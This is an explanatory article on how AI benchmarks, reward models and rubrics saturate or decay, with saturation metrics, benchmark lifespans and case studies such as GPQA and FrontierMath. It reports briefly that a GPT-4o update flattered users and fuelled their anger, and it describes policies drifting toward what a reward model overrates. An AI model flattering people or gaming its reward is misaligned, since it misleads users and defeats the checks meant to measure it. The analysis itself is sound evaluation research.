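# How Fast AI Evaluations Go Out of Date, and How to Forecast It

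## What does it mean for an evaluation to go out of date?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for scoring what an AI model produces. Developers use evaluations to compare models, to check whether a model has a dangerous ability, and to train new models. An evaluation goes out of date when its scores no longer give people the information they wanted. Often the evaluation has not changed, but the models have improved. John Pavlus writes in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that new tests for language models "get created and solved with clockwork regularity".

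An evaluator is anything that scores a model's output. The most important evaluators in AI development are benchmarks, reward models, and rubrics applied by a grader.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Moritz Hardt describes the basic recipe in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set.

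A benchmark is useful mainly for ranking models. Researchers who compared image classifiers across several datasets found that accuracy changed even between similar datasets, while the order of the models stayed largely the same. A benchmark that can no longer rank the leading models has therefore lost most of its value, even if every score on it is correct.

Developers also use benchmarks in safety work. Before releasing a model, a developer can give it tasks that would require a dangerous ability, such as carrying out AI research on its own, and argue from its failures that it lacks the ability. Once a model starts to pass, the test can no longer support that argument. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The outside evaluator METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous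 work, meaning it scored about as high as those tests allow. Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### Reward models

Reward models are used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process, which is called reinforcement learning. Developers show the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A program can rate the answer to a sum or a piece of code, but no program can check whether an apology to an angry customer strikes the right tone. For tasks like that, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.

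*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the standard recipe. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, so that it can score answers. In the usual formula, the gap between two answers' scores alone determines what share of people the reward model predicts would prefer each. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that about 73% would choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the policy to write answers that score higher, and in the simplest version no person looks at the answers again.

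### Rubrics and their judges

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. The grader is usually another language model, called the judge. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example rubric for a school problem that asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The criteria are the equations for perimeter and area, a valid method of finding the maximum, an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square, the answer of 144 square units, and a clear presentation. An answer of just 144 meets only some of these criteria, so a judge using the rubric can tell a lucky guess from a derivation.

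Some rubrics also weight their criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and reserves "essential" for facts and safety checks whose omission spoils the whole answer. Developers can use rubrics to compare finished models or to supply the reward in training. Either way, the score depends on the judge as well as the rubric, and judges have biases. Hardt notes that they tend to favour their own output.

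### Why a test informs only for a while

A times-table test cannot separate two toddlers, who both score zero, or two mathematicians, who both get full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains benchmarks the same way. A plot of score against ability is S-shaped. It is flat at the bottom, where models are far too weak for the test, then rises, then flattens again at the top. The bottom is not always zero, since blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25%. A better model gets a visibly better score only on the rising part of the curve.

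Epoch AI assigns each benchmark a difficulty, which determines where scores start to rise, and a slope, which determines how quickly they rise. If all the tasks are about equally hard, models soon go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. If the tasks range from easy to hard, scores rise more gradually and the benchmark has a longer useful life, meaning the period in which it still separates the leading models. This approach treats ability as a single number, which Epoch AI concedes is too simple, since developers can tune a model to do well on one benchmark without improving it elsewhere. Forecasters still write the curve as a formula and fit it to past scores.

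The curve flattens at the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that a fully capable model could honestly reach. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near the ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. In the paper, 29 of 60 language benchmarks had reached high or very high saturation on an index computed from the gaps between top scores. Leading models can also bunch together well below the ceiling. The paper calls this stagnation, and it can end when a new kind of model arrives.

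How long an evaluator lasts therefore depends on its use. It can rank models throughout the rise in scores from lowest to highest. A safety team can use it to rule out an ability only while scores are near the bottom, so the test may expire for that purpose while it still works for ranking. Training relies on differences between several answers that one policy gives to the same prompt. If those answers all get the same score, the policy can't learn from them, even if the evaluator ranks different models well.

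### How evaluators fail

The simplest way for an evaluation to go out of date is for models to reach its score ceiling, because this requires no fault in the test. The other ways involve a fault, and several can distort scores long before any model nears the ceiling.

Language models train on huge collections of web text, and researchers publish their benchmarks on the web, so test questions and answers leak into the training data. This is called contamination, and it turns the score partly into a measure of memory. Hardt compares a contaminated model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. People who compare models usually do not know what each one saw in training, so they cannot simply subtract the advantage. Hardt's remedy is to train each model a little further on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that all of them have prepared for the test.

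Tasks and answer keys can also be wrong from the start. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reviews the benchmark of the same name, which tests models on everyday jobs on a Linux computer, and reports serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. If a tenth of a test's tasks are broken, the highest score a model can legitimately earn is about 90%. A score well above that is suspect, because the model has probably seen the expected answers or learned the quirks of the automatic checker.

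Other answer keys were right when they were written but have since gone out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the most populated country in the world, so a model that correctly answers India loses the mark. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular tests of factual knowledge and checked the answer keys against the facts as of July 2025. The share of outdated answers ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, gave the current answer and got no credit for it on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate because the current facts came from an automatic search, which human checkers judged accurate about nine times in ten. Benchmarks that test other skills can age too. Epoch AI points out that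 about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet, so a redesigned website can suddenly make a task harder or impossible.

The remaining failure comes from training itself. Every evaluator overrates something, and a policy trained on its scores will tend to drift towards whatever it overrates. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thinks the new signal was only one of several changes that combined to cause the problem. Its standard tests and a small trial with users had both looked good before the launch, but none of its tests tracked flattery.

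These faults overlap, so it is hard to say which of them made a given benchmark go out of date. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also older, at an average of 51 months compared with 31. The flaws may have sped up saturation, or people may have had more time to find flaws in the older benchmarks.

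### Months between releases, or steps within a run

A benchmark goes out of date over months or years as developers release new models, but a reward model can go out of date within a single training run because the policy it scores changes at every step.

Wolf and colleagues explain that this happens because the reward model learned from answers the policy produced before training began. As training proceeds, the policy produces answers increasingly unlike those. The reward model's scores are least reliable at the high end, and training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. They can also retrain the reward model with new preferences collected on the policy's latest answers.

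The decay can be severe. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image-generation experiment in which the researchers kept the scorer fixed during training. Within one run, agreement between the scorer's ranking of images and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The image model was in effect scoring its own images, so this is probably a harsher case than most.

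Training does not always teach a model to inflate its reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model for 100 steps on questions with known answers, so its reward could be checked against the truth on all 25,600 samples. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, and the model did not learn to inflate it. The run was short, though, and a longer one might turn out differently.

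Even in that experiment, most of the feedback was of little use. The policy answered each question eight times, and in 57% of these groups the answers were all right or all wrong. A common training method scores each answer relative to its group's average, so a group with equal scores gives the policy nothing to learn from, even if the evaluator is accurate.

Rubrics go out of date in the same way, one criterion at a time. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts. Suppose that a rubric awards two points for including the setting that the user asked for. Early in training, some scripts forget it and lose the points. Later, every script includes it, so those two points no longer affect what the policy learns, though other criteria may still separate good scripts from bad ones. To measure how often a rubric failed to separate any of the answers, Chen and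 colleagues checked 100 prompts at intervals during one run and counted those where all the policy's answers got identical rewards. The share stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and had risen to 44% by step 1,000, even though the researchers were retraining the rubric writer in turns with the policy throughout.

### When saturation is good news

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used for years to test new machine learning methods. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the field considers the benchmark essentially solved. MNIST can no longer rank methods, but it has served its purpose, because its scores are good evidence that computers can now read isolated handwritten digits.

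Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral. If every leading model passes a valid test, meaning one that measures the skill it claims to measure, the models have acquired that skill. The test is still of some use, because a developer can rerun it on each new version to check whether an update has broken something.

It is hard to tell which skill a full score would show. According to Epoch AI, a full score on OSWorld would show that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can use a computer through its windows and menus. But a model could complete nearly half of the tasks with little use of either, because about 15% need only typed commands and it can do another 30% largely by writing short programs.

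## How can one tell that a benchmark is saturated?

### Human level, a full score or a tie at the top

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for saturation, so a benchmark can look saturated by one standard and still be useful by another. Some compare models with people. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reproduces a 2021 chart by Kiela and colleagues that sets the first result on each benchmark to -1 and human performance to 0, so that tests with different scoring fit on one axis. Akhtar and colleagues reject the human standard because human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently, and because a test can still distinguish between models after they outperform people. For example, a test on which people average 70% can still show that a model scoring 90% performs better than one scoring 75%.

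Others look at how close scores are to 100%, which means choosing a cut-off. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short message, and counted a dataset as saturated once more than half of the models scored above 80%. On SNIPS, a set of smart-home commands with only seven possible intents, 32 models passed that mark. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but very poorly on the other datasets, so SNIPS was too easy to be much use.

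The same 80% cut-off would mislead on other benchmarks, because the highest achievable score differs from test to test. Reshmi Ghosh notes that at least 6% of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong, so its ceiling is about 94% at most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no raw score threshold can show saturation on every benchmark.

The survey instead defines saturation as no longer being able to separate the models of interest, as Akhtar and colleagues do for the leading models. The choice of models matters a lot. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the best model on each benchmark with the median one, and dropped four benchmarks where the gap was under 0.05 on a normalised scale. That check suits a study of how benchmarks rank models in general, but a benchmark would pass it even if its five best models were tied, as long as the median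 model was well behind. Such a benchmark would not help somebody choose between those five.

Until recently, nobody had quantified ties among the top models across many benchmarks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, charted 3,765 benchmarks and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation, but they gave no quantitative test for it. Akhtar and colleagues built their saturation index to provide one.

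### The saturation index, step by step

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard with the gap that luck could produce. Luck matters because a benchmark is a sample of the questions it could have included. A model that would get 90% of all such questions right will score slightly above or below that on any particular 500. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score s on n questions, it is the square root of s(1 - s)/n.

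Akhtar and colleagues make one unusual change to this formula. They replace n with an effective size of n^0.5, its square root, so that the result does not depend too strongly on the length of the test. A benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. Writing s1 for the top score and s5 for the fifth, the rest of the calculation is:

- standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s1(1 - s1) + s5(1 - s5)) / n^0.5]
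- normalised gap: R = (s1 - s5) / SE
- saturation index: exp(-R²)

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Values below 0.01 count as very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth 0.86 on a test with 500 questions. The two s(1 - s) terms are 0.0900 and 0.1204, which add up to 0.2104. Dividing by 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.097. The gap of 0.04 is then 0.41 standard errors, and the index is exp(-0.41²), or about 0.84, which counts as high saturation.

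Using the full 500 instead of its square root shrinks the standard error to 0.0205 and raises R to 1.95. The index then drops to about 0.02, which indicates low saturation, even though the models and their scores are the same.

In this example the first answer is more sensible. By the usual convention, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real, and this one falls just short. The convention is also too lenient here, because it assumes that someone picked the two models before seeing the scores. If five models were equally good and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the first would still lead the fifth by about 1.6 full-size standard errors on average. That lead would give an index near 0.07, so with the full n, even five equally good models would typically count as low saturation.

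On other benchmarks the square root goes too far in the opposite direction. The table repeats the calculation with the full number of questions for five cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with n^0.5 | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
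| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, moves from high saturation to very low when all 1,000 questions are counted. Its gap is then 2.9 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. Other sources of noise exist, such as differences in how each developer ran the test, and using a smaller effective size makes some allowance for them. But nothing in the derivation justifies using the square root to set that allowance.

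The order of the five benchmarks is the same under both calculations, but all five change bins. On this evidence, the index is useful for ranking benchmarks by how crowded they are at the top, but it is a poor basis for declaring that a particular benchmark has passed a saturation threshold.

The bins can also conflict with a yes-or-no rule in the same paper, under which the top models are statistically similar if R is below 1.96. R is 1.23 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, so by that rule its top five models are indistinguishable. Yet its index is in the low bin, and Akhtar and colleagues describe the separation between the models as substantial. They are surely right, since R is 8.7 when calculated with the full 2,500 questions. The mismatch comes from applying an ordinary significance threshold to a deliberately inflated standard error.

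The formula also treats the two models' sampling errors as independent, even though both models answered the same questions. This simplification matters more when scores are close. If strong models tend to miss the same questions, much of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison, and a small gap is stronger evidence of a real difference than the formula implies. Correcting for this requires question-by-question results, which a leaderboard total doesn't include.

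### Saturated or merely stuck?

The index cannot be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are tied well below the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling because it has no independent estimate, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition.

LiveBench, for example, is updated regularly to limit contamination, and its leading models scored around 79%. Yet its index of 0.99 is higher than that of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as probable stagnation, but they had to look at the raw scores to do so.

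The index is also slightly skewed as a measure of saturation, because a given gap produces the highest index in the middle of the scale, where models may have the most left to learn. The same four-point gap on 500 questions gives an index of 0.93 between 48% and 52%, 0.84 between 86% and 90%, and only 0.54 between 95% and 99%. These values are correct as a measure of separation, since luck has the most influence on scores near 50%.

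The difference matters in practice because a stagnating benchmark can recover. In slides for the ICML conference in June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later ended. A team that had retired the test during the plateau would have discarded a benchmark that was still useful.

The obvious remedy is to report the top score alongside the index, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) did, using the same data for code, mathematics and question answering, plus seven writing benchmarks. Every mathematics benchmark with high saturation had a near-perfect top score. Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are more ambiguous, were highly saturated with top scores well below perfect, as were most of the writing benchmarks.

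Majumdar thinks some of these plateaus are permanent because of a "reliability ceiling", defined as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where X is the prompt and Y the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output without the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much the prompt reduces it. The ratio is 1 for a sum, because the question determines the answer. It is lower for a short story, because readers want different things and the prompt does not include their tastes. A model cannot supply this missing information itself. Some of it could be added, for example by letting the model search a database, but Majumdar holds that disagreements of taste leave a gap that no amount of context can close.

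That is a reasonable account of why a ceiling might be below 100%, but the plot is weaker evidence that these benchmarks have reached one. Jiang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the time-sensitive answers in Natural Questions were out of date, which could also hold scores down. Writing scores often come from a judge, but Akhtar and colleagues designed their standard error for the share of questions answered correctly and warn that judged scores need a different formula. The writing benchmarks may have reached a permanent ceiling, or a model that writes better may still score higher.

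### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept mainly those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text and had a decent leaderboard, then added some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These figures describe only well-known text benchmarks as of early 2026, and the count of 29 would change with a different effective test size. Because of the ceiling problem, that count also includes some benchmarks on which scores have stalled even though models haven't solved them.

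Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. The share was 42.9% among those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. Many benchmarks had therefore lost much of their power to rank the leading models within two years of release. After controlling for age, saturation was not significantly associated with a benchmark's popularity, measured by either its citations or the number of developer reports that used it.

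Larger tests were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger partly for this reason. The finding is to some extent built into the index, because the index depends on the number of questions. A gap between 90% and 86% gives an index of 0.95 on 50 questions, 0.84 on 500 and 0.47 on 10,000. The index uses the square root of the number of questions, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The advice is still good, because larger tests can detect smaller differences. But one can't conclude from the correlation that models take longer to master a large test.

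The paper draws a stronger conclusion about private tests than its data allow. Many people expected benchmarks with hidden questions to last longer, because their answers are less likely to leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference, and their slides list private test sets under the heading "Myth Busting". But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (another version of the paper counts eight). If secrecy halved the saturation rate, from 48% to 24%, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. The study gives no evidence that secrecy helps, but its sample is too small to show that it doesn't. In any case, secrecy can only prevent leaks, and a model that has learned the skill being tested will do well on hidden questions too.

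The comparison of answer formats is much better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that use closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 of similar age that use open ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in saturation. This is the best supported of the negative findings, and it counts against the idea that a benchmark will last longer simply because models have to write out their answers. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 49 months against 33, so age alone may explain the difference. Benchmarks with questions generated from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.

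Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models, were still unsaturated after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, which makes the comparison less reliable, and the reason for the difference may simply be that experts can write harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues did not include difficulty among the properties they compared, so they cannot say whether expertise helps in any other way.

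Finally, they put all the properties into one Bayesian regression, a model that estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. Secrecy, answer format and templates had no reliable effect. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks used to build it. A model with this many predictors can fit 60 cases closely without being able to predict new ones, so the 88% doesn't show that these properties explain nearly all of saturation. Test size, one of the predictors, is also used to calculate the index.

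The effect of age also has more than one possible cause. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the mechanism. Models also improved in general over those years, which alone would bring scores together near the top. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) makes the related criticism that comparing leaderboard scores does not show what in a dataset caused it to saturate.

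### Measures that use more than the top five scores

Measuring separation and remaining room independently can avoid confusing saturation with stagnation. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 158 benchmarks, using the scores that developers reported for 117 models between 2025 and April 2026. Its discrimination score combines the share of model pairs with clearly different results and the spread of the middle 80% of scores. Its anti-saturation score is mostly the distance between a weighted average score and 100%, with a small adjustment for how fast results have been rising. The overall index also includes a third score for how widely the benchmark is used to evaluate capable models.

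The two measures often differ. Tau2-bench Telecom, which tests customer-service agents, scored 0.90 for discrimination and only 0.11 for anti-saturation. It still separated the models in the sample very well, but left little room for higher scores. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was low on both, at 0.39 and 0.09. ZeroBench had plenty of room, at 0.87, and middling discrimination, at 0.52. A team deciding when to start on a replacement needs to see these differences, which a single number would hide.

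This approach also has weaknesses. Discrimination is calculated across all models with reported scores, so a wide spread among weaker models can hide a tie at the top. Two scores count as different if they are more than 2% of the observed range apart, however few questions the test has. If the scores span five points, a difference of just over a tenth of a point is enough. HumanEval, an old programming test with results from only four models, got a perfect 1.00 for discrimination. For scales with no maximum, Zhu and colleagues set the best result so far at 80 out of 100, so the room left for improvement is an assumption.

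A benchmark's number of questions can greatly overstate its power to rank models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models answered 143 of the questions correctly, and none answered another 5 correctly. Those 148 questions, over a third of the test, could not separate any two models. Another third of the questions supplied 69% of all the separation between pairs of models. Counting the questions that still separate the leading models would be a more principled way to discount a benchmark's length than taking the square root of n, but it requires access to individual answers.

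Even questions that every leading model gets right may contain some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this retrospectively, using earlier models to decide which questions were saturated. A question counted as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. The study then selected newer models' transcripts, the full records of how each model reached its answers, for saturated questions the model had answered correctly. It tried to predict from these transcripts how well the model would do on the harder questions.

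The best method was to have a language model compare a new model's transcripts with those of earlier models whose ability was known. Across 16 models, this cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the baseline's. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that each new model was only as good as the average model of the previous half-year. A forecast that allowed for steady progress would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the transcripts showed differences in ability between models with identical scores on the solved questions.

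Relying on this method to keep a saturated benchmark in use would be risky. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could repeat the test on older models, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten trials. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method also relies on the models' written reasoning, which companies that sell access to closed models do not consistently release. Removing that reasoning from the transcripts made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

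## How long do benchmarks last?

The saturation index and its alternatives describe a benchmark at one point in time. To estimate how long benchmarks last, we need dated scores and a single rule for choosing them, because two testers can get quite different results from the same model. For example, Anthropic reported that its October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%.

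### Thirteen benchmarks under one rule

In the table below, a score counts if the benchmark's makers, the model's developer or an independent tester published it, and if the model submitted one final answer per task. The model may use tools and write many drafts before choosing one. Systems that outside teams build around a model do not count. "By" before a date means the leading model had passed the threshold by then, possibly earlier. In the last column, a plus sign marks a benchmark whose latest score was still below 90%.

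| Benchmark | Tasks | Released | Leader at release | Reached 50% | Reached 90% | Latest score | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | abstract puzzles | Nov 2019 | 0% | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 98.5% (Sep 2026) | 73 |
| MMLU | college-level questions | Sep 2020 | 44% | by Dec 2021 | Dec 2023 | 93% (Apr 2025) | 39 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | Mar 2021 | 7% | Jun 2022 | May 2024 | 99% (early 2026) | 38 |
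| HumanEval | short programs | Jul 2021 | 45% | Mar 2023 | May 2024 | 99% (Apr 2025) | 34 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | Nov 2023 | 39% | Mar 2024 | Nov 2025 | 96% (Sep 2026) | 24 |
| OSWorld | everyday computer jobs | Apr 2024 | 12% | Sep 2025 | not reached | 85% (Jun 2026) | 26+ |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | Aug 2024 | 33% | Dec 2024 | Apr 2026 | 95.5% (Jun 2026) | 20 |
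| Cybench | hacking challenges | Aug 2024 | 18% | by Dec 2025 | by Jun 2026 | 100% (Jun 2026) | 22 |
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | Nov 2024 | 2% | Mar 2026 | by Sep 2026 | 94% (Sep 2026) | 22 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | Jan 2025 | 9% | by Feb 2026 | not reached | 65% (Sep 2026) | 20+ |
| ARC-AGI-2 | harder abstract puzzles | Mar 2025 | 4% | Dec 2025 | by Sep 2026 | 95% (Sep 2026) | 18 |
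| SWE-bench Pro | longer software tasks | Sep 2025 | 23% | Dec 2025 | not reached | 80% (Jun 2026) | 9+ |
| ARC-AGI-3 | games with unexplained rules | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 | 99.9% (Sep 2026) | 6 |

Most of the scores up to 2025 come from the papers and announcements that introduced each benchmark or model. ARC-AGI-1 had no language-model result at first, so its starting score is GPT-3's from 2020. HumanEval's starting score depends heavily on how many drafts a model is allowed per problem. OpenAI's first Codex models solved 29% of the problems with a single draft, and 45% when the best version chose one of 100 drafts. MATH's latest score is for a 500-problem subset.

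R&D World (2026) collected the June 2026 scores for software and computer use from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the February 2026 date for that test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives most of the September scores. The Cybench entry is the weakest because its 100% score comes from AI Updates' *Benchmark Update* (2026), which copied it from an unofficial site. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a Cybench score of 82% at the end of 2025.

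Reaching 90% is a datable milestone, but a benchmark can saturate at a lower score. OSWorld may never reach 90% because some of its tasks are faulty. It is probably close to its ceiling already, since the top three models in R&D World's June table scored 85.0%, 85.0% and 85.4%. Humanity's Last Exam has stalled much lower, with a leading score of 64.7% in April 2026 and 65.0% in September. On SWE-bench Verified, flawed tests and leaked solutions had made scores misleading before any model reached 90%.

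The entry for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how the testers connected the model to the games. R&D World reports that the best model scored 0.50% at launch. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that the same model scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface. Depending on which of these two scores is used, ARC-AGI-3 either lasted half a year or is still in use, and the choice greatly affects any average of benchmark lifespans.

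### GPQA lasted two years

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions, and other experts in the same field scored about 65%. Highly educated people from other fields scored 34% with web access, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. This checking was expensive, and according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a LessWrong essay, GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics.

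Scores rose slowly at first. In Epoch AI's own runs, Claude 2, a model from July 2023, got 35%, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 49%. Scores rose faster after the first reasoning models came out. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 60% in September 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 87% the following July. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record above 90% that November.

Since then, scores on the test have had little room to rise. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists 93.2% for a model from December 2025 and 94.4% for one from March 2026, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is a gain of about three points, or six questions, in nine months. Over the same period, the leading score on FrontierMath rose from 41% to 94%.

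Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks GPQA "was only really saturated in winter of 2025". In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast, he cites it as proof that a benchmark can remain useful after a change in how models work, since its authors wrote it before reasoning models in their current form were in sight. Some mathematics tests considered hard were saturated as soon as o1 came out. GPQA scores also jumped, but they were still far from saturation.

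Burnham attributes GPQA's longevity to the effort that went into its questions. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because FrontierMath took at least as much and lasted no longer. The subject matter probably helped too. Many GPQA questions require an obscure fact as well as a chain of deductions, and longer reasoning supplies only the deductions.

The LessWrong essay gives GPQA a much shorter life, saying it saturated "scarcely a year" after early 2024. Both accounts can be right, because they seem to use different standards. The best models overtook the human experts within about a year of GPQA's release. The benchmark could still distinguish those models from each other for roughly another year, and a person choosing between models would care about when it stopped doing so.

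### FrontierMath and its answer key

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems it had commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, so a computer can grade it, and guessing correctly is very unlikely. Scientific American reports that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems at first. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score to about 24%.

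Progress then looked gradual. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the best single run by October 2025 solved 29% of the problems. Burnham ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times to see how many problems it could solve at least once. The share rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, and the last added only 1.5 points. He then picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but it solved none of them.

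Pooling all of Epoch AI's recorded runs, across every model, raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57% (165 of 290). Burnham guessed that those models would solve at most 70%, however many times they were run. He allowed 10% for faulty problems, more than the original estimate of 7%, and concluded that about a fifth of the benchmark was beyond those models.

The allowance turned out to be far too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, having found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set, Tiers 1-3, and removed 5. In Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

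If every one of these errors had cost a correct model the point, the highest possible score on the old main set would have been about 57%. If only a third of the problems were fatally flawed, it would have been about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That was probably at least three quarters of the highest possible score. Some of the problems that had seemed out of reach in 2025 may have had a wrong answer in the key, but one would have to match the two lists of problems to know how many.

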